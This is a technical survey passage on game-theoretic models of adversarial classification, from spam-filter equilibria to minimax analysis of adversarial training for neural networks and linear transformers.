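In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled a spammer whose payoff falls with every change to a message. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added or replaced. The filter gains 1 for each correct label and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a genuine message, depending on the experiment.

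Dalvi and colleagues state, without including the proof, that this kind of game has an equilibrium if every possible change either costs one unit or is forbidden. Finding it takes time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message. They therefore computed a single round of best replies instead of an equilibrium.

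The round starts with a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a score for each word according to how much more common the word is in spam than in genuine mail. It blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer, who assumes that the filter will stay as it is, looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message below the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem and so NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes it manageable. If the cheapest disguise costs less than 20, the spammer uses it, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. Call the result $A(x)$. The filter then works out how likely the spammer is to have produced the message $x'$ that has arrived:

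$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

It puts this probability in place of the original one and picks the label with the higher expected payoff. On a collection of mailing-list messages with 481 pieces of spam, and with a penalty of 10 for blocking genuine mail, the filters missed the following numbers:

| Spammer's method | Missed by the original filter | Missed by the adapted filter |
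|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adapted filter also blocked fewer genuine messages. A message that looks slightly like spam is probably genuine, since a spammer would have disguised it. The recovery is impressive, but the filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, and the spammer did not expect it to adapt.

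When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds and let the spammer add words, play never settled. The spammer added words typical of genuine mail, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as evidence that a message was genuine. The spammer then dropped the words, and after the next retraining they counted as evidence again. The filter's payoff alternated between two values, similar to the way the players' best responses cycle in the example with two classifiers.

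### Prediction games with a single equilibrium

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) restricts the filter to a linear score and makes both players' costs convex to get an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The players move at the same time, and the sender represents everyone who sends e-mail, honest or not.

Let $x_i$ be the feature vector of training message $i$, with label $y_i=+1$ for spam and $-1$ for genuine mail. The filter chooses a weight vector $w$ and the sender chooses altered vectors $x_i'$. In the logistic version of the game, the filter and the sender minimise, respectively,

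$$\sum_i a_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i'}\big)+\tfrac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2
\quad\text{and}\quad
\sum_i b_i\log\!\big(1+e^{w^\top x_i'}\big)+\tfrac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2 .$$

The weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how much each message matters to each player, and each set sums to 1. The filter should give high scores to spam and low scores to genuine mail. The sender wants low scores for all messages, because high-scoring messages are blocked. The two players' goals therefore agree on genuine mail. The last term in each cost is a regulariser, which penalises large filter weights in the filter's cost and large alterations in the sender's.

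An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex in the score, the regularisers are strongly convex, all these functions are twice continuously differentiable, and both players choose from compact convex sets in finitely many dimensions. Uniqueness requires further conditions. It matters because, in a prediction game with two equilibria, the filter may play its strategy from one and the sender its strategy from the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Such a mismatch does no harm in a zero-sum game, where any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other.

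The uniqueness theorem of 2009 had a faulty proof. The mathematician Christian Kanzow found the error, which was to infer a property of a sum of two matrices from the eigenvalues of each. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced the theorem with one that adds three conditions:

- the two players' losses have the same second derivative at every score;
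- the product $\rho_F\rho_S$ is large enough, relative to the slopes of the losses and the weights of the messages;
- either $a_i=b_i$ for every message, or the cost of altering one message does not depend on how the sender alters the others.

In the logistic version, the first and third conditions always hold, and $\rho_F\rho_S\ge n\sum_i a_ib_i$ is enough for the second. If all messages matter equally, this is simply $\rho_F\rho_S\ge1$. The cheaper it is to alter messages, the more strongly the filter must hold down its weights. (The condition is sufficient, so a game that violates it may still have only one equilibrium.)

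The proof stacks the gradients of the players' costs, with suitable positive multipliers, into one vector $g(u)$, where $u$ contains both players' choices. At an equilibrium $u$, no permitted change lowers either player's cost, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge0$ for every permitted $v$. If $v$ were a second equilibrium, then $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge0$ as well, and adding the two inequalities gives

$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^\top(u-v)\le0.$$

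The three conditions guarantee that this product is positive whenever $u\ne v$, so there cannot be a second equilibrium.

### Letting the filter move first

Simultaneous moves are a doubtful assumption if spammers can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) dropped this assumption in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. In their game, the filter commits to $w$ based on the sender's predicted reply, and the sender then sees $w$ and minimises the sender's own cost. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the filter assumes the one that is worst for the filter. The filter no longer has to predict which of several equilibria the sender will play, so the equilibrium need not be unique.

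Problems with one optimisation inside another are NP-hard in general, even when everything is linear. Here the inner problem has a simple solution, provided that the sender may choose any feature vector. Setting the derivative of the sender's cost to zero gives

$$x_i'=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,b_i}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'(w^\top x_i'),$$

where $\ell_S'$ is the slope of the sender's loss. Every message moves straight against the filter's weights, by an amount that depends on one number $\tau_i$. The filter's problem then becomes a single optimisation over $w$ and these $n$ numbers. It is usually not convex, so standard software may stop at a solution that is only locally best. The freedom to choose any vector is also unrealistic for text, since a message cannot contain half a word.

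Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old e-mails from four collections and tested them on later ones, counting how often one method beat another by a statistically significant margin. The leader-follower filter with logistic loss beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5. Against the simultaneous-move filter of 2009, it won 16 times and lost 14. It also won 48 to 9 against a version that assumed a sender completely opposed to the filter, which supports the complaint that zero-sum models are too pessimistic for spam. However, the test messages were historical, so nobody had written them in response to these filters. The experiment measured how well each method coped with changes in e-mail over time and could not show which order of moves is more realistic.

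### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, placed no restriction on the shape of the classifier. Their defender meets an attacker with probability $p$ and a normal user otherwise. The attacker chooses one of finitely many types of behaviour $v$, while a normal user produces type $v$ with a known probability $P_N(v)$. The defender chooses which types to flag. If $c(v)=1$ means that classifier $c$ flags $v$, the payoffs are

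$$U_A(v,c)=R(v)-c_d\,c(v),\qquad U_D(v,c)=-U_A(v,c)-m\sum_{v'}P_N(v')\,c(v'),$$

with $m=\frac{1-p}{p}c_{fa}$. Here $R(v)$ is the attacker's reward, $c_d$ the cost of detection and $c_{fa}$ the cost of a false alarm. The attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This suits malicious apps, which make money until the store removes them, but not a spam filter that hides the message before anyone reads it, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge.

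The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But the false-alarm term does not depend on $v$. For any given defender strategy, adding this term to the attacker's payoff raises the payoff of every attack by the same amount, so the attacker's best replies stay the same. The attacker's new payoff is $-U_D$. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, and von Neumann's theorem applies. The defender's equilibrium mixture thus guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff, even against an attacker who plays badly or follows a script.

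With $n$ types of behaviour there are $2^n$ classifiers, but the defender needs only $n+1$ of them, those that flag everything whose reward is at or above some threshold. Suppose that normal users sometimes produce every type. The payoffs depend on the defender's mixture only through the probability of flagging each type. At equilibrium the defender never flags a type that the attacker does not use, since this would only cause false alarms. The types that the attacker does use must all give the same payoff, so those with higher rewards must carry a higher risk of detection. The probability of flagging therefore never falls as the reward rises, and any such pattern can come from a random threshold. (For types that normal users never produce, the defender can adjust the probabilities to fit the pattern at no cost.)

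Now order the distinct rewards as $r_1<\dots<r_n$. There is a lowest level $k$ below which the attacker never goes and the defender never sets the threshold. Above it,

$$\Pr(\text{threshold}=r_i)=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d},\qquad \Pr(\text{attack}=r_i)=\frac{m}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

The first formula holds for $k<i\le n$ and the second for $k<i<n$. The probabilities at the ends, including the probability that the defender flags nothing, are set so that each list sums to 1 and neither player can gain by changing strategy. Under the first formula, the extra risk of a bigger attack cancels its extra reward. Under the second, the attacker imitates each type of normal user in proportion to how common that type is, so the defender's gain from detecting attacks of a given type equals its loss from false alarms.

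Consider an app store in which one app in five is malicious. A malicious app can generate fake advertising clicks at a low, medium or high rate, with rewards 1, 2 and 3, and normal apps show the same levels of traffic with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $c_d=4$ and $c_{fa}=2$, so that $m=8$. There is no pure equilibrium. If the store flags nothing, the attacker chooses the high rate. If the store then flags the high rate, the attacker moves to the medium rate, and if the store flags only that, the attacker goes back to the high rate. The mixed equilibrium is:

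| Rate of fake clicks | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the attacker uses it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the store flags it | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The store sets its threshold at the medium rate with probability 1/4, sets it at the high rate with probability 1/4, and flags nothing with probability 1/2. The attacker then earns 1 at every rate, since the medium rate yields $2-4\cdot\frac14$ and the high rate yields $3-4\cdot\frac12$. The store gains $4\cdot0.6$ and loses $8\cdot0.3$ by flagging the medium rate, and gains $4\cdot0.2$ and loses $8\cdot0.1$ by flagging the high rate. The gains equal the losses, so the store is indifferent between flagging and not flagging each of these rates. It never flags the low rate, because doing so would gain 0.8 and lose 4.8.

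The store's expected loss is 2. If it had to use a single fixed rule, it could do no better than 2.8, which it would get by always flagging only the high rate. If instead the attacker had to commit to a single rate, the store's loss would be at most 1. The game in pure strategies has a duality gap of 1.8, which randomising closes.

Changing the cost of a false alarm to any other value between 1 and 2.5 changes the attacker's mixture but not the store's mixture or the attacker's payoff. Dritsoula and colleagues saw the same effect in a larger numerical example, where the attacker's payoff rose in steps as that cost increased. They also found that letting the defender observe a second feature helped most while the attacker did not know about it, and helped much less once the attacker had adapted.

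The threshold result requires $c_d$ to be constant. It would not hold for a tax fine that grows with the amount hidden, although Dritsoula and colleagues expect that ranking the attacks differently could give a similar result.

### Randomised prediction games

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added randomisation to the prediction games of Brückner and colleagues. Spammers already insert random text, and a filter that draws its weights at random is harder to probe. In the randomised game, the learner chooses the parameters of a probability distribution over the filter's weights, and the spammer chooses those of a distribution over the altered messages.

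An equilibrium exists if the parameters come from compact convex sets and each player's expected cost is continuous and quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. If every distribution were allowed, as in Glicksberg's theorem, quasi-convexity would be automatic, because expected costs are linear in the probabilities. But a mixture of two distributions from a parametric family usually lies outside the family, so quasi-convexity has to be assumed. For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues use the same kind of gradient condition as in the deterministic game.

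In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, the randomised classifiers achieved a better trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in training. These results are encouraging for randomisation in practice, but the tests compared only particular methods, so they do not show that the best possible deterministic classifier would have done worse.

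### What the restrictions bought

Dritsoula and colleagues could allow every possible classifier because their attacker had finitely many options, so the game could be written as a payoff table. In the game studied by Brückner and colleagues, there could be infinitely many filters and messages because the score $w^\top x'$ is linear in $w$ for a fixed message and linear in $x'$ for fixed weights. A convex loss applied to this score is convex in each player's own choice when the other's is fixed, so neither player needs to randomise.

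This second approach does not work for the error rate itself, because the 0-1 loss is neither convex nor continuous, and Brückner and colleagues had to replace it with smooth losses. It also does not cover neural networks, whose scores are generally not linear in their weights or inputs. The approach also relies partly on a penalty for altering messages, which makes the sender's problem strongly convex in the logistic game. An attacker with a budget $\varepsilon$ incurs no such penalty for changes within the budget.

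## Why the theorems do not cover neural network training

The linear scores and costly alterations that gave the spam games their equilibria are both absent when a neural network faces an attacker with a budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the training problem for this case as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ lists all the weights of the network, $\delta$ is the change to the input and $L$ is a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point $x^0$ in the ball around $x$ and repeats the step

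$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+s\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Each pixel moves by a fixed amount $s$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the ball if it falls outside. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point PGD found, and moves on to new data.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained this way correctly labelled 98.8% of clean test images and 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The method became standard, and it makes sense without a minimax theorem. But we would need one to show that the network has an equilibrium partner, a fixed attack against which no other setting of the weights does better.

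### Sion's conditions, one at a time

Sion's theorem requires two convex strategy sets, at least one of them compact, and a payoff with suitable continuity and curvature. Neural network training meets the conditions on the sets, since both are convex and the ball of permitted changes is also compact. It also meets the continuity condition if the loss is cross-entropy. Most networks are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(t,0)$ for an input $t$, and their scores vary continuously with the weights and the input.

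The curvature conditions fail. Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and the score

$$f(x)=a_1\max(b_1x,0)+a_2\max(b_2x,0).$$

With $(b_1,b_2,a_1,a_2)=(1,-1,1,-1)$ the score is $x$. Swapping the two hidden units gives $(-1,1,-1,1)$ and leaves the score unchanged. The average of the two settings is $(0,0,0,0)$, which gives a score of 0 everywhere. If the data points are $+1$ and $-1$, with matching labels, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx0.31$ for both original settings and $\log 2\approx0.69$ for their average. The settings with a loss of at most 0.5 therefore do not form a convex set, so the loss is not quasi-convex.

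The same thing happens in larger networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer never changes what the network computes, and averaging the weights over all the orderings gives a network whose hidden units are identical. If the loss were quasi-convex, this network would do at least as well as the original, so a hidden layer would never need more than one distinct unit.

On the attacker's side, quasi-concavity fails just as easily. Along the line between two points, a quasi-concave loss never falls below the lower of its values at those points. Two ReLU units and a constant can produce the score $1-|x|$. For an input at 0 with label $+1$ and a budget of 1, the loss is 0.69 at $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ but only 0.31 at $\delta=0$, so the average of the two best attacks is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points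 around each of several images and reached very similar losses every time. The points PGD reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and along the line between two of them the loss was highest at the ends and lower in the middle.

The failure on the attacker's side is easy to repair by letting the attacker choose a distribution from the reachable set. The expected loss is then linear in that choice, and the min-max does not change because randomising does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier. The same repair does not work for the weights, because a defender who randomises over networks has a different kind of classifier and may achieve a lower adversarial risk than any single network can.

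The error rate also violates the continuity conditions of Sion's theorem, which requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous in the attack and lower semicontinuous in the weights. If a score of exactly zero counts as an error, the 0-1 loss meets the first condition but not the second. For example, with the score $wx$ at $x=1$ and label $+1$, the loss is 0 for every positive $w$ but 1 at $w=0$. If a score of zero counts as correct, the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights but no longer upper semicontinuous in the attack. The 0-1 loss is also flat between its jumps, so its gradient there is zero and gives gradient methods no direction for an update.

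Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem leaves open whether networks of a given size have a duality gap on a given dataset.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

Training needs a good direction in which to change the weights, and there is a theorem about that which requires no convexity. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the largest loss $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ that any permitted $\delta$ can cause at one data point. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, assumes that the set of attacks is compact, that the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ for each attack, and that this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

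$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}\ h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of worst attacks on the current network. If there is only one worst attack, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at the attacked input. Training on attacked inputs is then gradient descent on the adversarial loss.

Mądry and colleagues went further and stated that the negative gradient at any worst attack, if it is not zero, is a direction in which $\phi$ falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that this is false when several attacks tie. The slides of Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* give a very simple counterexample, in which the loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that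 $\phi(\theta)=|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every attack is a worst attack. The attack $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the direction $-1$ raises $|\theta|$, as does a step in the other direction. Mądry and colleagues had shown that $\phi$ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall along the negative gradient. That inference is valid for a differentiable function, but $|\theta|$ is not differentiable at 0.

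The mistake also matters away from the minimum. Suppose a network has two weights and two attacks tie for worst, with gradients $(1,3)$ and $(1,-1)$. Moving along $(-1,-3)$ lowers the loss under the first attack but raises it under the second, so the adversarial loss goes up. Moving along $(-1,0)$ lowers both. In general, the steepest descent direction is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the gradients at all the worst attacks. Latorre and colleagues approximate this direction using several attacks at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same flaw for single examples, where a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input may make it more sensitive to others.

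Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near ties seem to be common. In Cevher's measurements, attacks from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found. With a near tie, the usual gradient is correct only for very small steps. In CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the signals between layers), the corrected direction made robustness rise faster early in training. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues note that current theory cannot explain why.

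Ties do less damage if the loss is convex in the weights. In that case, according to a version of Danskin's theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient of $\phi$, the slope of a plane that touches $\phi$ from below. Steps along negative subgradients can raise the loss now and then, yet they approach the minimum over time. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, also allow for an attacker who misses the maximum. If the attack at step $t$ falls short of the highest possible payoff by $e_t$, then after $H$ steps of a suitable size the average $\bar\theta$ of the weights satisfies

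$$\phi(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\phi(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{GD}{\sqrt H}+\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_t,$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the average over the data, $G$ bounds the gradients, and $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The first term vanishes with more training, but the second does not. A weak attack in training therefore leaves an error that longer training cannot remove. (They prove this for an attacker who pays a penalty for distance, but the argument works equally well with a budget.)

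Real networks also violate the theorem's other assumptions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never reach these points because they have measure zero. A general form of the theorem covers such losses, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) emphasises that it needs at least one optimal attack. A suboptimal attack can give an update direction of zero, which stops training. Compactness can also fail if the attacker chooses from a family of probability distributions, a problem that *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) avoids with extra assumptions.

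PGD finds only local maxima, for which Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker justification. A local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the gradient there is the right one against an attacker confined to that region. This argument holds when the maximum in the region is unique, but even then it covers only part of the ball. Their main evidence is that the adversarial loss, as measured by PGD, fell steadily during training.

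### Local solutions and what they cost

For ordinary training, the usual substitute for the best weights is a local minimum, where no small change of the weights helps. A local version of an equilibrium is the obvious counterpart, but it ignores that the classifier moves first. Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point instead. A pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ with payoff $F$ is a local minimax point if there is a function $h(r)$ that shrinks to zero with $r$ such that, for every small enough $r$,

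$$F(\theta^*,\delta)\ \le\ F(\theta^*,\delta^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta'-\delta^*\|\le h(r)}F(\theta,\delta')$$

whenever $\theta$ and $\delta$ are within $r$ of $\theta^*$ and $\delta^*$. The left inequality makes $\delta^*$ a local maximum. The right one allows the attacker to adjust after the defender has moved, where a local equilibrium would hold the attack fixed.

For example, let $F=-\theta^2+5\theta\delta-\delta^2$. If the attack stays at 0, the defender gains by moving $\theta$ away from 0, so $(0,0)$ is not a local equilibrium. But the attacker can reply to $\theta$ with $\delta=\theta$, which makes the payoff $3\theta^2$, so the defender does not gain from the move. The point $(0,0)$ is local minimax. Jin and colleagues showed that when the attacker's gradient steps are far larger than the defender's, the stable limit points of alternating gradient steps are local minimax points,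 apart from degenerate cases.

The definition of a local minimax point considers only replies near one attack, so it can fail when good attacks are far apart. Take $F=\delta^2-2\theta\delta$ with both variables in $[-1,1]$. The attacker's best payoff is $1+2|\theta|$, so the defender should choose $\theta=0$, where $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ tie. But if only replies near $\delta=1$ count, the defender appears to gain by raising $\theta$, because the attacker's better reply, $\delta=-1$, is too far away to count. The game therefore has no local minimax point, even though $\theta=0$ is the defender's best first move.

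Approximate local equilibria exist under mild conditions, but they can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that, for smooth payoffs and small enough $r$, it is PPAD-complete to find a point where neither player can gain $\alpha$ or more by moving at most $r$. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no fast general method of finding one is known. Computing an equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum is also PPAD-complete. By comparison, when a single player minimizes a smooth function, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point in a moderate number of steps.

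Their proof needed joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that if the two players face different joint constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff, one that is linear in each player's choice. With separate linear constraints, linear programming would solve the same game. Adversarial training has separate constraints, since the budget does not depend on the weights, so these results did not apply to it directly.

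In February 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* closed this gap by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the players have separate constraints, even if they choose from a hypercube. A limit on the change to each pixel confines the attacker to such a set. The result implies that no fast method works for all smooth payoffs, unless every problem in PPAD has one. It does not show that the losses of actual networks on photographs are among the hard cases. If the attacker's problem is easy, only a minimisation over the weights remains, and Jin and colleagues point out that efficient guarantees exist for that.

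### An equilibrium that training can miss

Even in a game with a good equilibrium, a natural way of training may fail to reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier that labels $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average signal. The payoff is the expected hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

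$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Suppose the players take turns and each makes the best reply to the other's last move. Let a feature have mean $0.01y$ and the attacker's budget be 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by $-0.02y$, so its mean becomes $-0.01y$. The classifier then does best with a negative weight. The attacker responds by shifting the feature the other way, its mean becomes $0.03y$, and the classifier returns to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign for two rounds in a row. If there are many such features and the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, the weights do not converge.

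The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium. The attacker moves robust features by the full budget but moves each non-robust feature only far enough to bring its mean to zero. It then carries no average signal in either direction, and the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. (The payoff is convex in $w$, so Sion's theorem would already give an equilibrium if the attacker could randomise. Their construction shows that a deterministic attack is enough.)

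In this game there is also a direct way to the equilibrium classifier. The strongest attack on a given $w$ has a formula, and substituting it into the payoff leaves a convex minimisation:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The new term charges each weight at a rate of $\varepsilon$, while a non-robust feature improves the average score at a rate of at most $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$.

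Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features. Training by turns gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the direct method gave 70% on both. On the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for training by turns and 80% for the direct method.

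In these experiments, the classifier took several gradient steps against each attack before the attacker replied (five by default in the MNIST test). With only one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Training by turns then lost about 10 points of accuracy with a second step and nearly 20 with a third. Danskin's theorem explains the difference. One step against a fresh attack follows the gradient of the adversarial loss, while further steps fit the classifier to an outdated attack. Mądry and colleagues used a new attack for every step, so their training is less exposed to this problem than the theorem might suggest. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also objects that equilibrium analyses of this sort cover only toy models, such as linear classifiers, and not the training of deep networks.

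### When the surrogate loss misleads the attacker

Training replaces the error rate with cross-entropy for both players. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this is right for the defender but wrong for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so the defender limits the error rate by lowering it, but the attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

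Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. At the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second point causes an error, but the cross-entropy is $-\log0.11\approx2.2$ at the first and $-\log0.49\approx0.7$ at the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first. This cannot happen with two classes, because cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores and always grows as that difference moves towards the wrong label.

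Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different goal. If $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

which means running one attack for each wrong label and keeping the most successful. If the result is positive, the attack causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted attack can. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the attacked point. The players now have different payoffs, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the minimax theorems do not apply to it even in principle. The underlying aim is still the zero-sum one of a low error rate under the worst attack.

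Robey and colleagues examined robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they compared ordinary PGD training with their own method, BETA, both with ten attack steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack of the best network seen during training and of the final one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

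| Training | Attack in the test | Best network | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD, 40 steps | 45.9 | 39.5 |
| PGD | APGD | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA | PGD, 40 steps | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| BETA | APGD | 44.3 | 44.1 |

BETA nearly eliminated the decline but did not raise the peak, so a developer who stops PGD training at the right moment loses little by not using BETA. Robey and colleagues take the result as a sign that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* instead attributes the overfitting to non-robust features that the network memorises once the training steps become smaller. The experiment fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second, because changing the attack also changes which features the network can memorise.

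BETA succeeded more clearly as a test of trained networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, its results after 30 steps were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack combines four attacks and takes much more computation. BETA still relies on gradient steps to find each maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that a network is safe at that input.

### Where the structure comes back

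Cross-entropy is not convex in a network's weights, but it is convex in the scores the network outputs, so a network that averages the scores of two others has at most the average of their losses. In the two-unit example, both networks compute $x$, so averaging their outputs gives $x$, whereas averaging their weights gave 0. The average of a network with $n$ hidden units and one with $m$ is a network with $n+m$ hidden units, so networks with one hidden layer and any finite number of units form a convex set of functions. If the inputs are bounded and the attacker chooses from the reachable set, this class meets all of Sion's conditions with cross-entropy as the payoff, so its duality gap is zero.

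This also limits the gap for networks of a fixed size. If some network of that size stays within $\alpha$ of the best function in the convex class at every input, and the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of score, then its adversarial loss is at most $M\alpha$ above the value of the larger game. The max-min for the smaller class cannot be below that value, because the defender has fewer replies, so the gap is at most $M\alpha$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* derives a bound of this form. The gap should therefore shrink as networks become more expressive, although $\alpha$ is hard to estimate for an image classifier. For the error rate itself, mixing classifiers restores linearity, and Meunier and colleagues proved that the gap is then zero. Neither result shows that gradient descent on the weights will find the best function or mixture.

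For one kind of network there is now a proof that training succeeds. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a simplified form without the usual non-linear attention. The network receives $N$ clean labelled examples of a new task, followed by an input that an attacker has moved by at most a Euclidean distance $b$. In each task, two classes have normal distributions with opposite means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, in a coordinate system that is rotated at random from task to task. If $b$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$, the adversarial Bayes classifier is linear in these coordinates, with weights

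$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where } \tau\ge0 \text{ solves } \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=b .$$

With no attacker, $\tau=0$ and features with little noise receive large weights. A larger budget raises $\tau$ and reduces the advantage of low-noise features. For two independent features with means 3 and 1, variances 1 and 1/4, and $b=1.7$, the solution is $\tau=1$. The best weights change from $(3,4)$ to $(1.5,0.8)$, which lowers the error rate under attack from 10.6% to 6.0%.

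Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer can come within a constant times $1/N$ of the lowest possible adversarial risk on every such task, including tasks not seen in training. Adversarial training on enough tasks leads to such a network, while standard training does not, even with unlimited data. These results apply to weights that minimise the training loss. For two layers, Kumano also proves that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches an optimal predictor.

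The loss is still not convex in the weights, because weights in different layers multiply one another. But the score is linear in the attacked input, so the strongest attack has a formula, as in the game of Balcan and colleagues. The proof depends on that simplification and on normally distributed data, so it is far from covering image classifiers.

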